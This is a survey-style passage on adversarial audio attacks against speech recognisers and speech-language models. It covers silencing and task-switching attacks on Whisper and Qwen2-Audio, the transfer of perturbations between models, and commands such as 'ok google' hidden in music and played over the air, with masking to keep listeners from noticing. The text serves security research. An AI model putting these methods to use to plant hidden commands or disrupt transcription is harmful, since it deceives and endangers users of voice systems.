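*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* tested such attacks on three recognisers with the same conformer encoder design. The attacker could either mix four seconds of noise into the start of the speech or place it before the speech. The target was "thank you" or an empty transcript. These are the shares of LibriSpeech's cleaner test recordings on which the attack produced exactly the target:

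| Output | Mixed in, empty | Mixed in, "thank you" | Before, empty | Before, "thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.35% | 98.74% | 99.54% | 99.92% |
| Transducer | 14.66% | 1.85% | 41.18% | 35.65% |
| CTC | 3.28% | 0.00% | 1.26% | 0.00% |

The attention decoder's weights stayed concentrated on the noisy beginning. The decoder wrote the target and ended the transcript without transcribing the rest of the speech. Even four seconds of silence before the speech raised the attention-based recogniser's word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9%, while the CTC recogniser's rate stayed at 3.6%.

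A CTC head goes through every frame, so it cannot stop early, and four seconds of noise at the start have little effect on a word spoken ten seconds later, except through the encoder. A transducer also goes through every frame, but noise placed before the speech may put its prediction network into a bad state before the first word. That would explain why attacks on the transducer worked better with noise before the speech than with noise mixed into it.

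The noise was very loud, and in the mixed-in attack on CTC its peak was about twice that of the speech. The attack counted as a failure whenever the output differed from the target, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the recogniser transcribed the speech correctly. When the aim was to cause any errors, universal noise hurt CTC most. On the cleaner recordings, it raised the WER to 106.1% for CTC, 87.5% for the transducer and 76.0% for attention.

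Universal attacks on the attention decoder had limits too. They succeeded 67% of the time when the target phrase was "to be or not to be", and less than 2% of the time when the attacker added "that is the question". Carlini and Wagner could make a CTC recogniser output much longer sentences, but they needed new noise for each recording.

### Special tokens in Whisper

Whisper has special tokens that mark the end of the text and specify the language and the task. An attacker can target any of these tokens, which an ordinary CTC recogniser lacks.

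*Muting Whisper* needed only one 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models. These sounds silenced the models on 97.8% to 99.7% of unseen LibriSpeech recordings, while random noise of the same length had no effect. Most failures were on long recordings, whose transcripts still became much shorter. The attack also worked on other speech collections and when Whisper was translating. In the conformer experiments, universal noise silenced the CTC recogniser on only 1% to 5% of recordings, although that noise was longer and far louder.

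An attacker can also change the task. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes Whisper translate foreign speech into English when its settings tell it to transcribe. They measured success as the average probability that the output was English, as judged by a language detector:

| Sound placed before French speech | Length | Amplitude limit | English output |
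|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% |
| Weak | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| Medium | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% |

The attack almost always either turned the whole output into English or left it all in French. The strong sound also reached about 95% on German and Russian, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. This sound is far from subtle. It lasts five seconds, and its limit of 2.0 hardly restricts the loudness, since audio samples usually range only from −1 to 1.

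A third method makes Whisper misidentify the language of a recording. Olivier and Raj did this to the medium model with very quiet noise, at 45 dB, and only 30 steps. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data. The output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the true and false languages. Using a single noise for all recordings was less effective but still added 20 to 40 percentage points to the WER.

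Developers could also build a choice of task or language into a CTC system. Peng and colleagues' OWSM-CTC, for example, can both transcribe and translate, so an attack that switches its task may be possible.

### Transducers are still little tested

Few attack studies include transducers. Olivier and Raj left them out of their 2022 comparison because the software they used had no trained transducer. The universal attacks forced a chosen transcript more easily on the transducer than on the CTC model, but were less effective on the transducer when the aim was to cause errors of any kind.

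The closest recent comparison is between the two versions of Parakeet that Shah and colleagues tested, a transducer and a CTC model of the same size and with almost the same accuracy on clean speech. The untargeted attack raised the transducer's WER by 69.1 points and the CTC model's by 71.2. This difference is too small to justify choosing one over the other for security.

There still seems to be no published comparison between a CTC head and a transducer on the same encoder for targeted attacks tailored to each recording, the kind against which CTC has looked weakest. Among more recent studies, Nafez and colleagues compared CTC only with Whisper. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a real-time attack against the CTC recogniser wav2vec 2.0 and raised its WER from about 2% to 36%, but did not train one against a transducer. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*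 reports almost complete success for targeted attacks on all the recognisers it tested when the recogniser used the same numerical precision as the attacker. It is hard to tell from success rates that high which recogniser can be fooled with the least noise.

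## Do attacks carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who lacks a private recogniser's weights can compute the gradient on a different recogniser, called a surrogate, and hope that the resulting audio also works on the private one. This often works against image classifiers, but the first large tests on speech found almost no transfer of chosen sentences. Later tests found a good deal of transfer, mainly between recognisers with self-supervised encoders.

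### Identical training, separate weaknesses

In *The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker who knows a model's design, training data and settings but not its weights. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They then picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with eleven target phrases, such as "open the door" and "take a picture". This produced 17,243 adversarial examples. None of them made another copy output the target phrase or rank it among its ten most probable transcripts.

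Using the same seed as well made no difference. Graphics processors carry out parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, so rounding errors vary from run to run. By the end of training, even these copies had different boundaries between transcripts.

To test whether these examples failed only because they barely succeeded on the surrogate, the same researchers made 239,968 more with projected gradient descent and kept only those for which the surrogate's confidence in the target exceeded 0.9. None of these transferred either.

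Some attacks did transfer when the target was close to the recogniser's original transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", the second most probable transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the second most probable transcript, 6.5% of the faint examples and 40% of the louder, high-confidence ones transferred. With the third most probable transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

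*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the conclusion that targeted attacks almost never transfer. It reports examples that carried over from DeepSpeech to commercial recognisers, including Microsoft's Bing service, and attributes the usual failures to weak features of the target phrase in the altered audio. Transfer is therefore possible, but 257,211 failures in a row suggest that it is rare for examples made in the ordinary way.

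### Why whole sentences rarely transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On DeepSpeech the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they switched to a tiny recogniser with about 250,000 weights that identified only the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies of each version and counted an attack as transferring when a second copy also output the attacker's chosen digit.

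| Version of the recogniser | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Original, one spoken digit per recording | 42% |
| Pictures of digits instead of recordings | 19% |
| Learned filters instead of fixed frequency features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

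Frame-by-frame output, which CTC trains models to produce, made attacks harder to transfer. The second recogniser must output every letter that the surrogate does, and a mistake in a few frames can turn "hat" into "cat". When models assign a single label to the whole recording, only that label has to match.

Length can explain only part of why attacks fail to transfer. Its effect looks like simple compounding. If each digit transferred independently with a probability of 0.42, all four would transfer 3% of the time, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. But at that rate a three-word phrase such as "take a picture" would transfer 7% of the time, and on DeepSpeech it never did. A real recogniser also has a much larger vocabulary and far more weights.

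Removing one obstacle to transfer is not enough to make attacks carry over between full-sized recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues used LibriSpeech to train several recognisers that had no recurrent layers, and no attack transferred between them. They expected real systems to stay resistant, because most of the features that block transfer also make a recogniser more accurate.

### Doing without the gradient or the recording

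An attacker who can send recordings to the private model may not need a surrogate. In 2018, Taori and colleagues attacked a CTC recogniser with a genetic search that scored each altered copy of a recording by the CTC loss of the target phrase. The search doesn't need the model's gradient, but computing the loss requires the label probabilities in every frame, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply. *The Faults in our ASRs* adds that such searches can take hundreds of thousands of queries for one recording, and that most services charge for each query. But its table of attacks includes Devil's Whisper (2020), which needed about 1,500 queries and only the text output of the commercial systems it attacked.

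Signal-processing attacks depend little on the trained network. They exploit differences between human hearing and the step that turns audio into frequency features, so they transfer easily between models and take at most about 15 queries. Abdullah and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such attacks could produce a chosen transcript only from audio that sounds like noise; with audio that sounds clean, they could make the transcript wrong but not choose what it said.

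An attacker can make universal noise without having the recording it will be added to. Neekhara and colleagues introduced such noise for speech recognition in 2019. Xie and colleagues describe the method as combining many small perturbations, each of which fools DeepSpeech on one recording.

### Self-supervised encoders share attacks

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) is the exception to the negative results, and it appeared in the same year as Abdullah's study of what caused them. The researchers made 85 adversarial examples from LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds. Each target was another LibriSpeech sentence of similar length, and the average SNR was 30 dB.

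The researchers minimised the summed losses of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third recogniser, Data2Vec. They also left dropout on, which disables random parts of a network at each step and so stops the perturbation from relying on peculiarities of a surrogate. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred.

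They then tried the same 85 files on twelve other recognisers. Success here is one minus the word error rate against the target, so 80% means that roughly four words in five were right. It doesn't measure how many recordings matched the target exactly.

| Recogniser attacked | Self-supervised pretraining | Success against target |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 80.9% |
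| Data2Vec Large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 66.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 55.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fewer transcripts | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 53.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 50.7% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 50.4% |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and two other collections | 21.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% |
| M-CTC Large | None | 7.5% |
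| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% |

As an untargeted attack, the noise raised the word error rate, measured against the real speech, to at least 100% on all eight pretrained recognisers and to between 63% and 91% on the other four.

Louder noise widened the gap between the pretrained recognisers and the others. At 22 dB, targeted success rose on seven of the eight pretrained recognisers, reaching 95.5% for HuBERT XLarge, but fell below 4% on each of the other four.

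Adding a language model also helped the attacker, by 8 to 17 percentage points. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so the language model corrected the remaining mistakes in their transcriptions.

### Pretraining, not CTC

The twelve recognisers differ in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues ran a narrower test comparing wav2vec 2.0 models with different amounts of pretraining, including two that they trained from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed speech. Each attack used one surrogate and 1,000 steps. The table gives character-level success rates, and even two unrelated English sentences score 15% to 20%.

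| Attacked model | Noise made on Large, 60,000 h | Noise made on Large, 960 h | Noise made on Large, no pretraining | Noise made on Base, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 60,000 h | 97.1% | 25.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Large, 960 h | 37.3% | 67.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Base, 960 h | 44.7% | 47.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Large, no pretraining | 7.5% | 11.2% | 99.9% | 22.9% |
| Base, no pretraining | 7.2% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 99.6% |

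Attacks transferred partially between pretrained models. They did not transfer in either direction between the pretrained models and the two models without pretraining, and they hardly transferred between those two.

All five models were trained to transcribe with CTC and have the same basic design, so neither CTC nor a common architecture is enough to make targeted attacks transfer between two recognisers. The results from the DeepSpeech copies also support this conclusion. The experiments do not show whether pretrained encoders with attention decoders would share attacks just as readily, because the pretrained recognisers tested had CTC heads. In practice, self-supervised encoders are often used with CTC heads.

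Poor accuracy does not explain why the models without pretraining resisted, although they were much less accurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3%. To check this, Olivier and colleagues also attacked pretrained models that had seen only one or ten hours of transcribed speech and had WERs of 24.5% and 11.1%. Noise from the two large pretrained surrogates still achieved 37% to 43% on these models.

Transfer was also much weaker in this test than in the main experiment. Word-level success with a single surrogate was often zero. An attacker who wants a readable sentence seems to need several good surrogates and many more steps.

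### An explanation from shared features

Olivier and colleagues attribute these results to how specific the attacker's target is. An attack on a common image benchmark chooses one of ten labels, while an attack on speech chooses one of about $10^{26}$ sequences, even if the target is only five English words long. A more specific target depends on more features of the audio, so the second model must have learned more of the same features for the attack to carry over.

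Two experiments tested this idea. The first made an attack on an image classifier more demanding by requiring it to dictate several of the most probable labels in order, instead of just the top one. The attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the surrogate, but its transfer rate fell from above 30% to about 10%, which is chance. The second made an attack on speech recognition less demanding. It used five small CTC recognisers trained without pretraining, and the attack only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these examples transferred.

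Self-supervised pretraining could increase the overlap because it trains the encoder to fill in hidden stretches of audio. Learning nearly everything about the sound helps with this task, so two such encoders are more likely to learn the same features. A recogniser trained only on transcripts needs just enough features to tell words apart, and because speech is redundant, two such recognisers can learn different ones.

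Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap, so this remains a hypothesis. The WavLM result fits it poorly. WavLM's pretraining data included the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks as the surrogates', yet WavLM transcribed only about a fifth of the target words. Pretraining also taught WavLM to remove noise, which may have changed its features.

*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses similar representations, low-level features from speech representation models, to guide the perturbation. Adding this method to existing attacks improved transfer across three modern recognisers.

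### Noise for words nobody has said yet

All attacks on whole recordings assume that the attacker has the audio beforehand. In an attack on live speech, the noise must start before the speaker has said the words it is meant to spoil. Xie and colleagues try to compensate for the missing audio by predicting those words.

Their system listens to the first one to four seconds, and wav2vec 2.0 transcribes them. The language model Llama 3 8B continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A small network, the generator, then turns the audio heard so far and the text into three seconds of noise at 20 dB. Training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to make the correct transcript $y$ of the whole recording as improbable as possible:

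$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{CTC}}\big(x + G_\theta(x_{\text{heard}}, w),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the generator and $w$ is the partial transcript with its predicted continuation. After training, the generator produces noise for a new recording in one pass, instead of the thousands of steps in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

In the attack's best case, with one second of speech as input and no delay before the noise, wav2vec 2.0's word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. The same generator without any text produced an error rate of 15.15%, and a reimplementation of an earlier attack on live speech produced 12.23%.

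The best case assumes that all this computation takes no time. Xie and colleagues measured 564 to 729 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, nearly all of it spent on the language model. Their results for different delays, averaged here over the four listening times, show how much of the advantage remains:

| Delay before the noise | With predicted words | With the real words | Without text | One noise for all recordings |
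|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 16.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

At realistic delays, the prediction adds only two or three percentage points. With no delay, predicted words worked better than the real ones, which is strange because a correct forecast should help more than a guess. Xie and colleagues conclude that having text helps the generator, even if the text does not match what the speaker says next. Some of the differences may come from unstable training, because results at non-zero delays varied erratically between settings.

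They also report that the attack outperformed projected gradient descent that had access to the complete recording. That comparison used only 40 steps, so it is weak evidence of the most damage an attacker could do with full information.

### From wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT, but not to Whisper

Xie and colleagues then played the same noise to recognisers that the generator had never trained against. In the best case it raised HuBERT's WER from 2% to 19.05%. Whisper-small stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Averaged over all twelve combinations of listening time and delay, the results were:

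| Noise | Model it was made on | The other CTC model | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Generator, made on HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| One noise for all recordings, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

These figures cover whole recordings, although the noise lasts only three seconds. Within those three seconds, HuBERT's median WER was 55.6% in the best case, while Whisper's median was zero in every test.

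Several kinds of noise failed on Whisper, so Xie and colleagues place the limit of transfer between CTC recognisers and those with an attention decoder. Their experiments don't isolate the decoder's effect, because Whisper also differs from the two CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, in other ways. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, much of it noisy, and had no self-supervised pretraining. It takes frequency summaries as input instead of raw samples and outputs word pieces instead of letters. Its encoder can use clean speech from anywhere in a 30-second window. The two CTC models, by contrast, have similar encoders trained on the same kind of audiobooks.

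Olivier and colleagues found that CTC models without pretraining also resisted transferred attacks, so the encoder is a more likely cause than the output layer. Playing Xie and colleagues' noise to two other recognisers could settle the question. One would be a CTC recogniser without self-supervised pretraining, and the other would have an attention decoder on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder.

A different kind of attack does transfer between Whisper and CTC models. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, convert the recording into the features of WavLM, a self-supervised encoder, instead of adding noise to the audio. They alter the features to make the correct transcript improbable for Whisper-small, then turn them back into sound with a speech synthesiser.

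The resulting audio gave word error rates of 75.4% on Whisper-small itself, 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC recogniser and 39.8% on a HuBERT one. Most ordinary noise made on Whisper-small transferred poorly to the two CTC models, so the barrier to transfer that Xie and colleagues found seems to apply in both directions for added noise.

One possible reason for Liao and colleagues' success is that their attack searches among the features of an encoder closely related to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, even though the loss comes from Whisper. The attack's strength is also hard to compare with that of added noise at a fixed SNR, because the synthesiser rebuilds the entire recording.

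### Private recognisers built on public ones

Many companies fine-tune a public speech recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker who knows or guesses which public model a company started from has an excellent surrogate for the private one.

Commander Song, an attack that hides commands in music, transferred from the open recogniser Kaldi to the commercial iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech. *The Faults in our ASRs*, a 2020 survey, suggested this was likely because iFlytek had fine-tuned a Kaldi model.

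In 2026, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned their two CTC models and two Whisper models, then attacked them with untargeted noise. They made the noise using only the original public versions, without querying the fine-tuned models. At an SNR of at least 27 dB, it raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. The effect was often close to that of an attack with full access. The noise still transferred after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

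This weakness does not depend on CTC, since the experiment included both CTC recognisers and Whisper. It is also consistent with Whisper's resistance to noise made on wav2vec 2.0, because wav2vec 2.0 is much less similar to the public Whisper than a fine-tuned Whisper is.

Targeted attacks also carry over between closely related models. In one of Olivier and colleagues' tests with a single surrogate, noise made on a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on 960 hours had a word-level success rate of 54% on the same pretrained encoder fine-tuned on 100 hours. The rate was only 11% on a larger wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained separately on the same speech, and zero on Data2Vec.

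Speech language models raise the same concern because many contain a public encoder. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal attack on Qwen2-Audio, a seven-billion-parameter model that uses the encoder from Whisper-large-v3. The attack computes a single noise signal from the encoder's output vectors alone, without passing gradients through the language model, and applies it to speech collections that were not used to compute it.

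*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) uses a prepared sound to silence Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite Speech. A 3.2-second sound silenced the eight-billion-parameter Granite model on 98.5% of recordings, whereas 0.64 seconds had been enough for Whisper medium. The sounds also worked with other instructions, such as a request to translate, and on speech in other languages. Such transfer between tasks and recordings is easier than transfer to a model with different weights.

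An attacker knows more about a private system built on a public encoder if the developer freezes the encoder instead of fine-tuning it, because the attacker can then compute exact gradients for everything up to the encoder's output. The text-free attack on self-supervised encoders needs only those gradients.

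## Do the attacks work through the air, and can people hear them?

Carlini and Wagner fed their altered files directly into the recogniser. A voice assistant receives audio through a microphone, so an attacker usually has to play the sound aloud near it. Researchers have made recognisers output chosen phrases this way, but noise that still works after playback is usually loud enough for people to notice.

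### What playback does to a perturbation

Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce only a limited range of frequencies, so any part of the perturbation outside that range never reaches the recogniser. In the playback tests in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, placing the loudspeaker too close to the microphone spoiled the attack, because the sound was loud enough to overload the microphone and cut off the peaks of the waveform.

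The room adds echoes. The microphone picks up the direct sound, followed by weaker copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. If $h_k$ is the strength of the sound that arrives with a delay of $k$ samples and $\sigma$ is the background noise, the microphone records

$$r_n = \sum_k h_k\,(x+\delta)_{n-k} + \sigma_n$$

The list of strengths $h$ is the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. It changes whenever someone moves the loudspeaker, the microphone or a large piece of furniture.

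Echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. For example, an echo that travels 8.6 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives a quarter of a millisecond later. In that time a 2,000 Hz tone goes through half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels it, while a 4,000 Hz tone goes through a full cycle, so the echo makes it louder. An attacker who doesn't know the room cannot predict these changes.

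The attacker also doesn't know exactly when the recording will start. At 16,000 samples a second, a 20-millisecond frame contains 320 samples, and the recording can start at any of them. The recogniser may therefore divide the perturbation into frames differently from how the attacker expected.

Ordinary speech survives playback through the air much better than a perturbation tuned to exact sample values does. Carlini and Wagner's examples lie just past the point where the transcript changes, so even faint random noise stops them from working. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, the recogniser's word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 4.47% to 15.42%, while the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 100% to zero.

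### Preparing for many rooms at once

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for a perturbation that works in many different ones. Carlini and Wagner had already averaged the loss over random noise, and the same objective can also average over impulse responses:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathbb{E}_{h,\sigma}\big[L(h * (x+\delta) + \sigma,\; y^*)\big]$$

The symbol $*$ stands for the sum over echoes above. At each step, the software simulates how the audio would sound in several rooms and combines the gradients. Changes that help in one room but hurt in another tend to cancel, so the changes that accumulate are those that help in most rooms. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, which simulate printing and photographing a picture.

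The impulse responses can come from real rooms or from a simulator. *Imperio* (2019), an attack on hybrid systems that combine a neural network with a hidden Markov model, reports that simulated impulse responses produced more robust examples than measured ones, so an attacker may not need access to the target room.

### Short phrases hidden in music

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) used this approach against DeepSpeech. They hid three short phrases in two four-second clips of music, a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. Their simulation used 615 recorded impulse responses, added random noise and restricted the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary equipment reproduces well.

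They played the results through a loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. They also broadcast them by FM radio to a portable receiver in the same room. For every combination of music and phrase, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the exact target in all ten plays by each route. These are the SNRs of those versions:

| Target phrase | Hidden in Bach | Hidden in Owl City |
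|---|---|---|
| hello world | 9.3 dB | 11.8 dB |
| open the door | 5.3 dB | 13.4 dB |
| ok google | 0.2 dB | 2.6 dB |

At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music. The song needed less noise than the cello for every phrase, perhaps because the singer's voice already contained some of the needed speech sounds. The perturbation can be quieter if the attacker accepts some failures. Versions of "ok google" that worked at least half the time had SNRs of 4.2 dB and 8.7 dB.

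The success rate would probably be lower than 100% in a new room. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each and picked the quietest one that always worked. This took more than 18 hours. A version with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 20 plays about 12% of the time, so some of the chosen versions may have passed by luck. A real attacker would also rarely be able to test the audio in the room beforehand.

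For "hello world", the attack worked without simulated echoes, but the perturbation then had about two and a half times as much energy as the music. Including the echoes reduced the perturbation's energy by a factor of 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City. Without the limit on frequencies or the random noise, the attack failed.

Yakura and Sakuma then asked 25 people to listen to each of the six versions in the table. Depending on the version, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal in the music, which they compared to birds in the background or a bad phone connection. Nobody made out the target phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When given eight phrases to choose from, most said they were not sure. The others gave 46 answers, and six were right, about as many as random guessing would produce.

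### Hiding noise under louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. For example, when a strong tone plays at 1,000 Hz, a tone at 1,100 Hz must be louder than usual before people notice it. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear.

An attacker can use the same hearing models to decide where to put noise. Software calculates a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$ in each short stretch of the original recording. Qin and colleagues penalise the perturbation only where its level $p_\delta(k)$ exceeds that threshold:

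$$L = L_{\text{att}}(x+\delta,\, y^*) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of frequencies. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, noise at 35 dB adds nothing to the sum and noise at 45 dB adds 5.

Masked noise can have more energy and still be harder to hear. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 LibriSpeech recordings as "open the door", with and without a masking term. The masking term made the noise stronger, lowering the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but it raised an automatic estimate of speech quality from 3.3 to 4.0, out of a maximum of 4.5.

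### Listening tests without CTC

Masking also works against recognisers that do not use CTC. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues attacked Kaldi, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The network needs a target label for every frame, so they used forced alignment to place the false words where they best fitted the existing sounds. In one test, this reduced the WER against the target from 64.29% with evenly spaced words to 36.43%, and made the noise less audible.

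Hiding the noise made the attack less accurate. After 500 steps on speech recordings, the WER against the target was 2.14% without a masking limit, 11.07% when the noise could exceed the threshold by 40 dB, and 138.21% when it could not exceed the threshold at all. Running the attack longer helped. With up to 5,000 steps and the 40 dB allowance, it produced the exact target in 98 of 100 attempts.

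Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings over headphones. The listeners' error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody recognised the hidden text. In a second test, 27 listeners rated the sound quality of the masked versions above that of the unmasked ones, but usually still preferred the original. The altered files were fed directly into Kaldi, so these results do not show whether the attack would still work if the recordings were played aloud in a room.

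Qin and colleagues ran a larger listening study with examples from their attack on an attention recogniser, Lingvo. They recruited 80 people online and asked them to use headphones:

| Judgement | Original | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Thought it identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The test in the first row is closer to a real attack, because the victim has no clean copy for comparison. In that test, the masked examples were not significantly noisier than the originals. When listeners heard both and picked the more natural one, they chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

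These quiet examples worked every time as files but never in the simulated rooms. To make them more robust, Qin and colleagues optimised them over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. They then succeeded about 63% of the time, but every listener noticed noise. Adding masking reduced the share of listeners who noticed noise to 83%, but also lowered the success rate to about 50%. Even these versions did not fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

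### Does quieter noise have to be weaker?

A newer experiment found that hiding the noise made it more robust, which is unexpected because the attacker gives up some of the noise's strength to hide it. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played attacks on the CTC recogniser wav2vec 2.0 through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop's built-in microphone. The optimisation accounted for more than 700 simulated rooms at once, the limits of the equipment, and random shifts in time.

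The loss combined CTC with a masking penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ began at zero. The software raised the weight slightly each time the recogniser output the target in all the simulated rooms. Protopopov planned to continue until the weight reached 1 but stopped at 0.15. Each row below describes two attack files, each of which Protopopov played ten times:

| Simulation used | Exact matches, λ = 0 | Exact matches, λ = 0.15 | WER against target | Computing time |
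|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 40% | 44% → 9% | 1.0 → 11.5 hours |
| No equipment limits | 0% | 20% | 45% → 20% | 1.4 → 8.2 hours |
| No time shifts | 0% | 10% | 83% → 24% | 0.5 → 5.0 hours |
| No rooms | 0% | 0% | 86% → 87% | 0.3 → 1.1 hours |

The improvement may not come from masking, because a file with a higher $\lambda$ had also gone through many more optimisation steps, which alone could have made it more robust. To separate the two effects, one could run the attack for 11.5 hours with $\lambda$ fixed at zero. The success rates are also uncertain, because 40% means that four out of ten plays of a single file succeeded.

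The noise became less noticeable but remained audible. Protopopov could not make it much quieter because the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with $\lambda$, and 10,000 steps took just over two days.

### Spoiling a transcript

Playback is less of an obstacle when the attacker only needs the transcript to be wrong. Liao and colleagues' attack alters the features of a recording and resynthesises it. They played 100 utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 7.45% for the originals and 78.23% for the altered versions.

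The altered speech also sounded natural. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable, and people who transcribed the altered recordings had a word error rate of only 5.47%. Liao and colleagues call the playback test preliminary because the phones faced the loudspeaker and the volume never changed. The attack needs the whole recording in advance, so it cannot hide a live conversation.

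In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) designed a privacy tool that plays noise through a loudspeaker in the room to stop nearby devices from transcribing live speech. The noise must be ready before the words it is meant to disrupt, so a network uses the last two seconds of speech to compute half a second of noise, which plays half a second later. They trained the network to maximize DeepSpeech's transcription errors across the many ways a sentence might continue.

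The noise peaks at 0.8% of the speech's peak, and Chiquier and colleagues compare it to a quiet air conditioner. They measured these error rates by adding the noise to LibriSpeech recordings digitally:

| Noise added | DeepSpeech WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Random noise at the same level | 12.8% |
| Gradient attack computed on past speech | 20.5% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% |
| Gradient attack that knows the whole recording | 100.9% |

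The network adapts to the speaker's words. When Chiquier and colleagues swapped the noise between recordings, the WER fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. Adding a language model to DeepSpeech raised the WER to 87.6%, because the language model split invented words into several real ones. People who transcribed the recordings made only 4% more errors with the noise than without it.

The method has serious gaps as a privacy tool. It does not protect the first two and a half seconds of speech, and the user cannot choose which recogniser an eavesdropper runs. On wav2vec 2.0, which the network had not trained against, the WER was only 28.0%, so most of the conversation would remain readable. Chiquier and colleagues also tried the noise in two real spaces, but they give only a few sample transcripts and no error rate. Xie and colleagues later improved on the attack by predicting the speaker's next words.

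### How realistic is the threat?

The attacker had the model's weights in most of the targeted attacks above, and the successful playback tests mostly used a few short phrases at close range. Short phrases are enough for many voice commands, so that limit provides little protection, and distance may not provide much either. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites earlier work that succeeded at up to six metres, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and listener.

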